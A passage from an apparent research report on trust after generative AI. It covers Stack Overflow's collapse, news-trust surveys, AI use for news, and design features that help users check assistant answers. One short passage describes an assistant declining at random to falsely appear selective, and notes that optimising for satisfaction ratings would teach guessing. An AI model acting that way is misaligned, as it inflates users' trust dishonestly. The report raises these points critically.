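The comparison may understate the effect, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell by 22% and questions with an accepted answer by 26% in a simpler before-and-after count.

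The decline then continued. Programmers asked only 1,304 questions in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个* (2026). The article, from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, uses Stack Overflow's public database.

This decline began before ChatGPT. A programmer in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* traces it to 2014, when moderators began closing many more questions and the site came to feel unwelcoming. Huxiu reports that nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted. The number of questions began falling faster in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

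The earlier trend can't explain the near-total collapse, though. From 2016 to 2022, the weekly number of posts fell by about 7,000 a year. At that rate, there would still have been about 35,000 posts a week in the summer of 2026.

### A worse site or a quicker alternative?

Programmers might have left Stack Overflow because AI answers had made it unreliable (abandonment), or because they could get answers from an AI assistant in seconds without the risk of having their question closed as a duplicate (substitution).

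Most of the evidence suggests that people used ChatGPT in place of Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript. ChatGPT's training data had the most examples of these languages, and it could answer questions about them best. Votes per post also hardly changed, which would be surprising if bad AI answers were taking over the site. However, votes are a crude measure of quality, and these cover only the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

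The kinds of questions that disappeared fit the same explanation. Han and colleagues had an AI model classify 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about a third to 7%, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 54%. In a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, and questions that combined topics in new ways reached 41% of all posts within seven months.

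These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't mean that people ask more hard questions than before. Late in 2022, Stack Overflow had around 26,000 questions a week. If 15% of them were advanced, that makes about 4,000. In July 2026 it had only about 300 questions a week in total, so even if all of them were advanced, the number of advanced questions fell by more than 90%. Easy questions declined first, but hard ones have mostly gone too, so it is misleading to say that AI left the hard ones to people. This order of decline is also what we would expect from substitution, because assistants improved greatly over these years.

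A quick answer does not seem to be all that mattered, because communities on Reddit, a site of discussion forums, saw no fall comparable to Stack Overflow's. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities where people ask for the kind of information that a model can supply, and ruled out a drop of more than 3.4%. Earlier work by Burtch and colleagues, summarised in *Good Question!* (2026), found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming communities either.

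Reddit's communities have stronger social ties than Stack Overflow's. People may go to Reddit partly for company or to hear about other people's experience, whereas Stack Overflow discouraged chat and offered little except answers. Many programmers had also disliked Stack Overflow's strict moderation for years. AI assistants gave them an alternative, so people probably left both because they disliked the moderation and because they could get answers elsewhere. But leaving over strict moderation isn't abandonment in the sense used here, because it has nothing to do with whether the answers were right.

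### Why the experts might leave

People who ask questions and people who answer them may have different reasons for leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland argues that AI discourages experts through what he calls "signal compression", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*. When anyone can post an answer that looks expert, experts get less recognition for their answers and have less reason to write them.

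This is close to Akerlof's argument, with recognition in place of money. Experts who need enough recognition to make answering worthwhile stop when readers can no longer tell their answers from pasted AI ones. Their departure would count as damage from AI content even if every reader still trusted the site.

A drop in answers can't confirm the theory by itself, because experts also have fewer questions to answer. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed Stack Overflow users before and after ChatGPT's release, but couldn't reliably identify which of them had started using AI. It suggests interviews and surveys to find out how contributors' views of AI affect their decisions to ask, answer or leave.

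Substitution could also lead users to abandon the site later. When questions move to private chats, experts have fewer to answer on the site, and some leave. The remaining questions may then get slower and worse answers, which would give even loyal users a reason to go. The site would then be less reliable, even if no AI answers had appeared on it.

### What programmers say about AI

Stack Overflow's annual surveys show that programmers use AI heavily but don't trust it much. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the 2025 survey, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it, as ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports.

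Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company announced that 87% now had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because the new question offered these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
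| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company added up every answer that begins with "I trust it". But the largest group trusts AI only when its work is easy to check, so they rely on the check at least as much as on the AI. Someone who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen that answer in 2026 without changing their mind. Relying on checks is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, and programmers can often check AI's work by running the code. Only 23% trusted AI for many tasks, and fewer than 7% included important decisions.

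Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also supports the idea that people are substituting AI for the site. In the survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. In a smaller survey published by Stack Overflow (2026) in March, only 1% used AI alone and half used it together with Stack Overflow. A senior manager at the company argued in October, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that people have changed how they get the site's knowledge but the knowledge hasn't disappeared. That is fair for old answers, but a site that receives 300 questions a week will be of little use for checking what an assistant says about next year's software.

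These surveys are poor at detecting whether people leave. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so programmers who left in disgust are the least likely to see the invitation. The number of responses fell from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, so the survey may be losing the people whose reasons would be most informative.

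### What would show abandonment

Researchers could get the most direct evidence by taking a random sample of people who were active on Stack Overflow in 2022 and asking those who have stopped posting why they stopped. People don't always know their own reasons, so it would also help to see what they did next. A programmer who replaces Stack Overflow with an assistant has probably found something quicker, while one who goes back to reading manuals or asking colleagues has accepted a slower method and is more likely to have lost trust in the site.

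Comparing topics on Stack Overflow would do little to show whether AI answers drove people away or people left because they could ask an assistant instead. Both explanations predict that activity fell most on popular subjects such as Python, where people could most easily post AI answers and where assistants were also the best substitute for the site.

A better test would look at Stack Overflow users who had no easy access to an assistant, such as those using the English-language site in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. If they had also left, and had sooner left the topics with more AI answers, convenience couldn't be the reason.

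Amazon already holds the records needed for a similar test with books. Researchers could compare customers who happened to buy a book that later drew well-supported accusations with similar customers who bought a different book on the same subject. If the first group then returned more books or kept to authors they knew, that would mean they had become more careful. It would count as abandonment if they bought fewer books from Amazon altogether without switching to another format or asking an assistant instead.

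## What long-running surveys show about trust in news and in AI

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and the evidence from Amazon and Stack Overflow covers only two websites. Surveys that repeat the same question every year cover far more people and began before ChatGPT was released. They show trust in news at its lowest recorded level across dozens of countries, while the share of people who use AI to get information has more than tripled in two years. A lot besides AI changed in those years, so the rise in AI use may not explain the decline in trust.

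### The Digital News Report

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* is a yearly survey of how people get news and what they think of it. For the 2026 edition, the polling company YouGov questioned more than 97,000 adults online in 48 markets, most of them countries, according to the Philippine news organisation VERA Files (2026). The survey has measured trust since 2015 and counts people as trusting the news if they say they can trust most news most of the time.

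The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of respondents said they trusted the news in 2026, the lowest share yet, and that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. The share concerned about false news rose to 62%. Trust in the most used news brands held up better than trust in news in general, and the lead author, Jim Egan, said people still largely trust the providers they know best.

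The count of 29 markets is weaker evidence than it sounds. With about 2,000 people in each market, chance can make two yearly results differ by three points. If nobody's trust had changed, about half the markets would still have shown a fall. The average is stronger evidence because, with nearly 100,000 respondents, chance would rarely move it by more than half a point.

The fall was also recent and uneven. The Reuters Institute's 2025 overview put trust at 40% for the third year in a row, four points below its level at the height of the pandemic. The 2026 figure is a record low by one point. The previous low, 38%, was in the early 2020 edition, almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

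An online survey misses people who aren't online. This matters little in Denmark but much more in India or Kenya, where internet users tend to be richer and more urban than other people. Each market contributes about the same number of respondents, so a pooled average gives Ireland about as much weight as India. The survey also covered far fewer countries in 2015 than it does now, and adding countries where people trust the news less would lower the average even if nobody had changed their mind.

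It is hard to answer yes to this question. A person who reads two good newspapers and thinks poorly of the other twenty on sale would have to answer no, although their approach is close to what O'Neill meant by placing and refusing trust intelligently.

### American polls, where trust rose

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1972 how much trust and confidence they have in the mass media "when it comes to reporting the news fully, accurately and fairly" (as quoted in Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*). In September 2026, 33% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", up from a record low of 28% a year earlier.

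Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the five-point rise mainly to Republicans. Fischer (2026) reports in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* that their trust rose from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%. If about three in ten respondents were Republicans, their change alone added roughly four of the five points.

Gallup's 2025 poll had a margin of error of four points. The difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly six, so the overall rise is just small enough that it could be chance. But the change among Republicans is too large for that, and Pew Research Center surveys also found a rise. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 62% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations in September 2026, up from 56% a year before. Trust rose modestly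 in both parties and in all age groups.

Two polls of the same country in the same month produced shares of 33% and 62%. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) reports that in a third poll, by the research centre AP-NORC and the data organisation USAFacts, no more than 27% of people had high trust in any of the sources listed.

| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Answers counted as trust | Share |
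|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC and USAFacts, July–August | National TV news | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" | 22% |
| Gallup, September | The mass media, on reporting fully, accurately and fairly | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 33% |
| Pew, September | Information from national news organisations | "A lot" or "some" | 62% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how much trust each poll requires before it counts someone as trusting. A person with moderate trust can choose "some" and count as trusting in Pew's survey, but would be unlikely to choose "quite a bit". A headline that only a third of Americans trust the media therefore depends heavily on Gallup's wording.

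The long-term trends differ too. Gallup's figure was 32% in 2016 and 33% in 2026, while Pew's fell from 76% to 62%. This is partly because of the starting year. Gallup's figure was at a low point in 2016 and had recovered to 40% by September 2020. Pew has also changed its question wording over time.

### How much of the fall could be due to AI?

Most of the decline in Americans' trust in news happened before generative AI reached the public. In Gallup's surveys, trust fell from 55% in 1998 and 1999 to 32% in 2016. In Pew's surveys, it fell from 76% in early 2016 to 61% in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Four years later, after AI-made pictures, articles and videos had become widespread, Pew's figure was 62%.

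The international timing also fits poorly with the idea that AI caused the 2026 drop. In the *Digital News Report*, trust in news stayed at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while AI assistants went from a novelty to weekly use by a third of people in several rich countries. AI could still have caused the drop after three years with no visible effect, since the fakes improved and people may have needed time to notice them.

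Politics explains the large changes in trust more easily than AI does. Fischer writes that Donald Trump's election in 2016 drove a historically wide gap between the parties. Democrats' trust climbed to 76% in 2018 before falling back, and Republicans' nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Members of both parties encounter the same AI tools and much the same fakes, so these can't easily explain why their trust moved in such different directions.

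The steepest fall in the 2026 *Digital News Report* was in the Philippines, where trust in news dropped from 38% to 28%. VERA Files reports that this happened amid deep political divisions, sustained attacks on the media, and a shift towards social media, video platforms, creators and AI tools. The survey can't show how much each of these, including AI, contributed to the fall.

These results could easily hide a small effect of AI. If fakes had lowered trust in American news organisations by two points while returning Republicans raised it by eight, Pew would have recorded the same rise of six. The international fall is also small enough for AI to have caused it. Assuming that trust follows a bell curve, a drop from 40% to 37% is about 0.08 SD, close to the fall that followed a four-minute quiz about AI fakes in the SZ experiment. Repeated worries about AI fakes could plausibly move a national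 average by three points, but so could an election campaign.

The rise in concern about false news doesn't show whether AI-generated content has changed people's trust in news. People worried about false news long before AI could write it, and those who hear politicians call the press fake may report the same concern as those who have seen a convincing deepfake.

### When the mix of sources changes

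Average trust in news can also fall because more people get their news mainly from less trusted sources, even if nobody trusts any source less. Suppose 45% of people trust the news they get from established outlets, 25% trust the news they get from platforms such as TikTok, and people asked about "news" think of whichever they use most. If the share who mostly use platforms rises from 30% to 40%, average trust falls from 39% (0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 25) to 37% (0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25).

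The drop equals the gap in trust between the two kinds of source multiplied by the share of people who switch, here 20 points times 10%, or two points. With the same gap, a three-point fall would need 15% of people to switch, which is probably too many for one year. So changes in the mix of sources people use could explain some of the decline from 2025 to 2026, and more of the decline over a decade.

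In 2026, for the first time, more people worldwide got news through social media and video networks than through television or through news organisations' own websites and apps. The University of Oxford notes that the shift to these networks is happening at all ages, and that 56% of people aged 18 to 24 have never regularly read a newspaper.

AI assistants have so far contributed very little to it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Even if all of them had switched from established outlets and trusted none of the news an assistant gave them, average trust in the example would fall by less than half a point.

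If the mix of sources is responsible, trust in individual outlets should stay level while trust in news as a whole falls. The stronger results for the most used brands in 2026 fit this explanation, but they would also fit if people had grown suspicious of news in general while still trusting the outlets they know. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people which sources they had in mind when they answered.

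The distinction helps determine whether the fall in trust is a mistake. If platforms carry less accurate news than newspapers, people who move to platforms and trust the news there less are judging correctly. They may still end up worse informed because the news they now read is less accurate, and a campaign to raise their trust would not help them.

### Use of AI has tripled, mainly because it is quick

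Surveys of AI assistants cover only a few years. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries (Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US) in August and September 2026. YouGov recruited the respondents online and used quotas to match each population by age, gender, region, education and political leaning. The researchers don't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful.

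Six of the nine countries also took part in 2024 and 2025. The earlier figures on overall use come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

| Used in the past week, six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant, for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| AI, to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| AI, to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Getting information is the most common use of AI, and news is a small part of it. In 2026, 24% of people had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). People who use AI for information say they now use search engines and news less, and that their use of search engines has fallen more. Programmers also use Stack Overflow less, and the reason seems to be mostly that they found something quicker.

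Many people see AI answers without looking for them. In the same survey, 57% had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine in the past week, more than had opened an AI assistant. By O'Neill's reasoning, exposure that people didn't choose is weak evidence of trust.

Most people who use AI trust it. Among those who used it for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, and the shares were similar for advice (76%) and news (72%). But when Simon and colleagues asked people why they used AI, only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. More people cited speed and ease (64%) or being able to ask in ordinary language (56%).

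These results don't contradict each other. The question about reliability asked for a comparison, and someone who trusts both an encyclopedia and an assistant can still pick the assistant because it answers in seconds. Trust may also be something people need before they use an assistant at all but rarely think about afterwards, and so seldom give as a reason for using one.

The 75% also covers only the 18% of adults who had used AI for factual questions in the past week, so about one adult in seven both used AI this way and trusted the answers. People who lose trust in an assistant tend to stop using it and so drop out of this group. Suppose 100 people try an assistant, 60 come to trust it, and half of the other 40 stop using it. A survey of the remaining 80 users would find that 75% trust it, although only 60% of those who tried it do.

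It is hard to say whether this trust is too high. The broadcasters' audit found serious inaccuracies in about a fifth of assistants' answers on the news, but it tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable test covers the ones people were using in autumn 2026. Knowing more about AI may make people slightly more careful. Simon and colleagues gave respondents true-or-false questions about AI. Those who scored higher had heard of more AI tools, but among people equally aware of the tools, higher scorers used and trusted AI slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for this difference. The correlation is weak, and it doesn't show that knowledge caused the lower use and trust.

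### Who trusts news from a chatbot

The 2026 *Digital News Report* asked all respondents, including people who never use AI, whether they trusted news from AI chatbots. In total, 20% did, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people with little or no experience of such news.

For trust of 44% among users and 17% among non-users to average 20%, users must be about 11% of the sample, close to the 10% who get news from chatbots every week. If the share of users doubled, trust among the whole public would rise from 20% to about 23%, even if trust within each group stayed the same.

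Trust among users is 44% in this survey but 72% in the one by Simon and colleagues a few months later. Trust is unlikely to have grown that quickly. One survey covered dozens of countries and the other nine. This survey also asked about news from chatbots in general, whereas Simon and colleagues asked people about the answers they had received themselves. A person may well be satisfied with those answers and still hesitate to call chatbots a trustworthy source of news.

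People are also warier of AI in a newsroom than in an assistant. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, 12% felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with news made mostly by AI under human supervision, and 67% with news made by people. These figures don't contradict the 72%, because they cover the whole public and the 72% comes from a small group of enthusiasts. Unlike people who choose an assistant, a newspaper's readers also haven't chosen to involve AI.

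In countries where more people trust chatbots for news, more people use them, and the same is true of individuals. The link between trust and use is much stronger for chatbots than for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people choose to ask a chatbot for news, whereas they come across news on social media whether or not they trust it. This is plausible, but while trust may lead people to use a chatbot, a few good answers may also lead users to trust it.

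A third of people who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People who doubt their newspapers may be using chatbots to check them. Whether that is wise depends on how reliable the chatbot is, and people who can't judge a newspaper's reliability will find the chatbot's just as hard to judge.

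Others say they check for themselves. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they often or always click through from a chatbot to the original article. That is more than two in five of the people who use chatbots for news. For search engines, 19% of all respondents said they often or always click through. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify a story or learn about its source. These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents tend to give answers that sound good. Records of actual behaviour suggest much less clicking.

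### Is surveyed trust a measure of anything?

The journalism scholar Emily Bell thinks the news industry has focused far too much on these numbers. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The trust trap*, published in December 2026, she calls trust one of the least reliable ways to judge the quality of journalism. She argues that trust in serious news outlets falls when populist governments deride them, however good their reporting is. People also trust a likeable person more easily than a capable institution, and trust has little to do with whether an outlet makes money. After 2016, foundations and technology companies paid for many programmes to rebuild trust in news, and Bell thinks these achieved little for the money.

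The surveys support much of this. Republicans' trust in journalism nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, although journalism did not become that much more accurate. In Pew's series, trust in national news organisations fell from 67% in March 2025 to 56% that September, and a change in the quality of reporting is very unlikely to explain an 11-point drop in six months.

Some answers also seem to express anger more than belief. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* reports that in 2024, 36% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the mass media, more than the 31% who trusted it at least a fair amount. Taken literally, having no trust at all would mean disbelieving even the football results. The poll can't show whether people meant it literally. If they did, more than a third of Americans trust the media too little, because even a mediocre newspaper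 gets most of its facts right.

A defender of the surveys can accept all of this and reply that a poll about trust measures what people believe about a source, not how accurate the source is. If an outlet's reporting is excellent but half the country won't believe it, both the outlet and the country have a problem, even though the outlet's journalists may have done nothing to cause it. Bell's objection is strongest against people who treat trust as a grade for journalism, and O'Neill's old complaint about campaigns to raise trust also applies to them. Bell's objection is weaker against using surveys to learn what the public believes, which is half of what we need to know to judge calibration.

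The surveys also predict behaviour fairly well for chatbots, which people have to seek out, and less well for social media. Stated trust was a poor predictor in the SZ experiment, where it fell slightly while reading rose. It is probably a better predictor when people freely choose whether to use a source and have few reasons besides trust to use it.

These questions also can't show whether trust is too high or too low, even with a perfect audit for comparison, because the share of people who trust a source doesn't measure how accurate they think it is. Suppose everyone correctly believes that an assistant gets 80% of its answers right. Half of them think 80% is good enough to say they trust it, and the other half want 95%. In a survey, 50% will say they trust the assistant, which looks like far too little trust in a source that is 80% accurate, even though everyone has judged its accuracy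 correctly.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked people how many out of ten answers they expect an assistant to get right. Researchers could then compare the replies with an audit of the same assistant on the same kinds of question. Someone who expects nine right answers when seven are right in the audit is too trusting, and researchers wouldn't have to guess what "a fair amount" means. The replies would be noisy because people are often bad at such estimates, but they would be on the same scale as the audit.

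In the existing surveys, comparisons within one survey are more reliable than the absolute levels of trust. If the same people, answering the same question on the same day, trust their usual newspaper more than TikTok, differences in wording can't explain the gap. A change over one or two years is credible mainly when a second survey series that uses a different method agrees with the first, as Gallup's and Pew's did in 2026.

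### Following the same people

Gallup and the *Digital News Report* question a fresh sample each year, which shows the net change in trust but not how many people changed their minds. If trust falls from 40% to 37%, three people in every hundred could have stopped trusting the news while nobody else changed, or 20 could have stopped while 17 others started. The first would suggest slow erosion, and the second would suggest that the public is reacting strongly to something, in both directions. Researchers can distinguish between the two by using a panel, which questions the same people repeatedly.

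A panel can also show whether average trust changed because people revised their opinion of the same sources or because they switched sources. In the invented example where average trust fell from 39% to 37%, it would show that people who stayed with newspapers trusted them as much as before, and that the whole drop came from people who had moved to platforms.

A panel is most useful for showing whether the distrust or the exposure to fakes came first, which a single survey can't do. If researchers measure a person's trust in the news in January and again in June, and record what that person saw in spring, they can at least check whether trust fell after the fakes appeared.

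Panels are also more precise, because much of the noise in a yearly comparison comes from surveying different people each time. With two separate samples of 2,000, the margin of error on a change is about three points. If the same 2,000 people answer twice, and their answers have a correlation of about 0.7, as answers to such questions often do, the margin is below two points, so a two-point fall in one country would be detectable.

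*Misinformation in action*, the American study that linked exposure to misinformation with lower trust in mainstream media, surveyed the same people before and after the 2018 midterm elections and recorded which websites they visited in between. The study took place four years before ChatGPT, so it concerned fake news written by people. Pew also draws its respondents from a standing panel, and some of the Americans who answered in 2025 probably answered again in 2026, but its published trend compares the totals for each year rather than individual people's answers.

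Researchers designing a panel for this purpose would ask about named outlets and assistants as well as "the news". They would also record what people read, since people's own reports of clicking and checking are so doubtful, and they would have to run the panel for several years. People who distrust institutions are probably also the most likely to stop answering surveys, so trust could appear to recover because the most distrustful had left. Even with a good panel, researchers couldn't rule out that something else, such as an election, made people both see more fakes and trust the news less. To rule that out, they would have to assign part of the exposure at random, for example by giving some members a monthly warning about AI fakes and comparing them with the rest after a year.

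## Designing AI assistants so that trust follows accuracy

Most people who use AI assistants say in surveys that they trust them, but the surveys don't measure whether people trust the right answers. The company that makes an assistant can influence this by helping users notice which answers to doubt. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but the results were modest and some methods backfired.

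### When is an answer worth checking?

Checking every answer would remove most of the benefit of asking an assistant. A sensible rule is to check when the chance of an error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and a check costs 2, in minutes, euros or any other unit. If an error would cost 100, the expected loss from not checking is 5, so the check is worthwhile. If an error would cost 20, the expected loss is only 1, and the user should accept the answer. The break-even point is an error that costs 40. (This assumes that checking always reveals the error. If it does so only half the time, the break-even point rises to 80.)

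A company can make answers easier to check, or it can tell users which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant marks 20 answers as doubtful, including 4 of the wrong ones. A marked answer then has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked answer has a 1.25% chance. A user who loses 100 from each error can now check 20 answers instead of all 100 and still catch four of the five errors. A user who loses 20 from each error previously had no reason to check any answers, but now has reason to check the marked ones.

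*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the work of checking AI output limits its use more than the frequency of errors. It advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether staff can trace its citations. Almost no trials of new systems report on either of these, though nearly all report accuracy.

### Stating uncertainty

The marks in that example are useful because marked answers are wrong more often than unmarked ones. If an assistant sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, users can't rely on its stated confidence to choose what to check.

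Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty to users. The 192 participants were Americans with university degrees who did not work in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them, and they could also open the AI's links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on the words the AI was least sure of.

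None of the three ways of showing uncertainty made people more accurate. They got 66% of the questions right without uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although its answers were no better. People who saw the diagram opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Perhaps the diagram looked so thorough that checking seemed unnecessary.

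The researchers chose common methods of estimating uncertainty, which are often overconfident about wrong answers, so better estimates might have helped more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes work in which matching an AI's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the AI's accuracy. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

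In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's probabilities overcame 37.5% of its wrong predictions, while people who saw AI-written explanations overcame 16.2%. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Before showing users its assistant's uncertainty, a company should at least measure whether the assistant is wrong more often when it expresses doubt.

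### Declining to answer

An assistant can also withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. If a right answer does the user 10 units of good and a wrong one does 100 units of harm, declining is better whenever the chance of error is above about 9%. If a wrong answer does only 10 units of harm, the assistant should answer unless it is more likely to be wrong than right. An assistant that gives medical advice should therefore decline much more often than one that recommends films.

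*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that people consider an AI's answers more accurate when it sometimes refuses to answer. Its 599 participants rated answers to 18 questions from an AI that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. They were most satisfied with correct answers, followed by false answers and then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it only when refusals were rare.

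A company that trained its assistant to maximise these satisfaction ratings would teach it to guess. But participants lost nothing when an answer was false, whereas someone who had taken the wrong medicine because of a false answer would probably have preferred a refusal.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after an AI assistant had declined to give advice. The analysis covered 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Some received AI advice on every decision. Others received no advice on two of the decisions and were told that the AI advised only when its input was likely to help. The researchers looked at the last two decisions, on which everyone received advice.

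Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of the AI's advice rose from 38% to 53% when it had sometimes declined to give any. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. The confident users also found the task less tiring when the AI sometimes declined, which may explain why they accepted its advice more often.

All the advice in the experiment was sound, so greater acceptance did no harm. But the AI declined at random, and its advice was no better than the advice given to the other group. Confident users therefore trusted it more because it falsely appeared selective. A company could exploit this by making a mediocre assistant decline now and then.

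Users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research, disagreed about refusals. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user called an "I don't know" answer very useful, while another said that repeated refusals would send them to Google.

An assistant that always answers may also discourage users from admitting when they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to respond, but with AI advice available they almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made them decline more often, though still far less than people without AI. The researchers designed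 the questions to make the AI fail, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. Participants' reluctance to say "I don't know" is more worrying, because admitting ignorance gives people a reason to look further.

### Showing the supporting passage

When an AI assistant links to a long article, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Showing that sentence beside the claim makes checking easier, so more answers are worth checking.

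In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans judged 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, and another against the three paragraphs that best matched each answer. A third group read an AI-written explanation of whether each answer was right.

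If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the paper's figures for accuracy and overall acceptance give the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

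The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time, and readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as they did with the full article, with a discrimination score of about 65 percentage points. With the AI explanation, the score fell below 40 points. This drop is hard to see in overall accuracy because people who read the explanations accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were right. Their accuracy was 81%, compared with 86% for the full article, a difference that could be due to chance.

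The experiment was a hard test for explanations because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though real assistants often defend their own answers too. People who used the paragraphs also rejected about one right answer in six. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would reject about 15 right answers in every 100 to catch four errors. This would matter less if they opened the full article before rejecting an answer, which the experiment did not allow. The full article seemed to help most with answers that summarised several points, for which three paragraphs may leave out something important.

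Ordinary source links also help somewhat in matching trust to accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Adding links raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with its wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Adding an explanation instead raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

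Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right only 37% of the time after opening a link, compared with 24% when they didn't open one. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links in the study were genuine and relevant, but false citations also raise trust, so a company that displays sources needs to make sure they support the claims.

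More detailed displays have had mixed results. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations attached to individual claims about data made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate, compared with no explanation. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer to evidence from research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but did not clearly rely on the AI less in their writing. They had limited time and a new tool to learn, so a longer trial might show more.

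### Publishing error rates by subject

An assistant that is 95% accurate overall can be much less accurate on some subjects. Suppose it is wrong on 1% of geography questions and 20% of questions about medicine doses. If the effort of checking an answer counts as 2 and the harm from an error as 20, the geography answers aren't worth checking (expected harm of 0.2) but the dose answers are (expected harm of 4). A user who knows only the average error rate of 5% would check neither.

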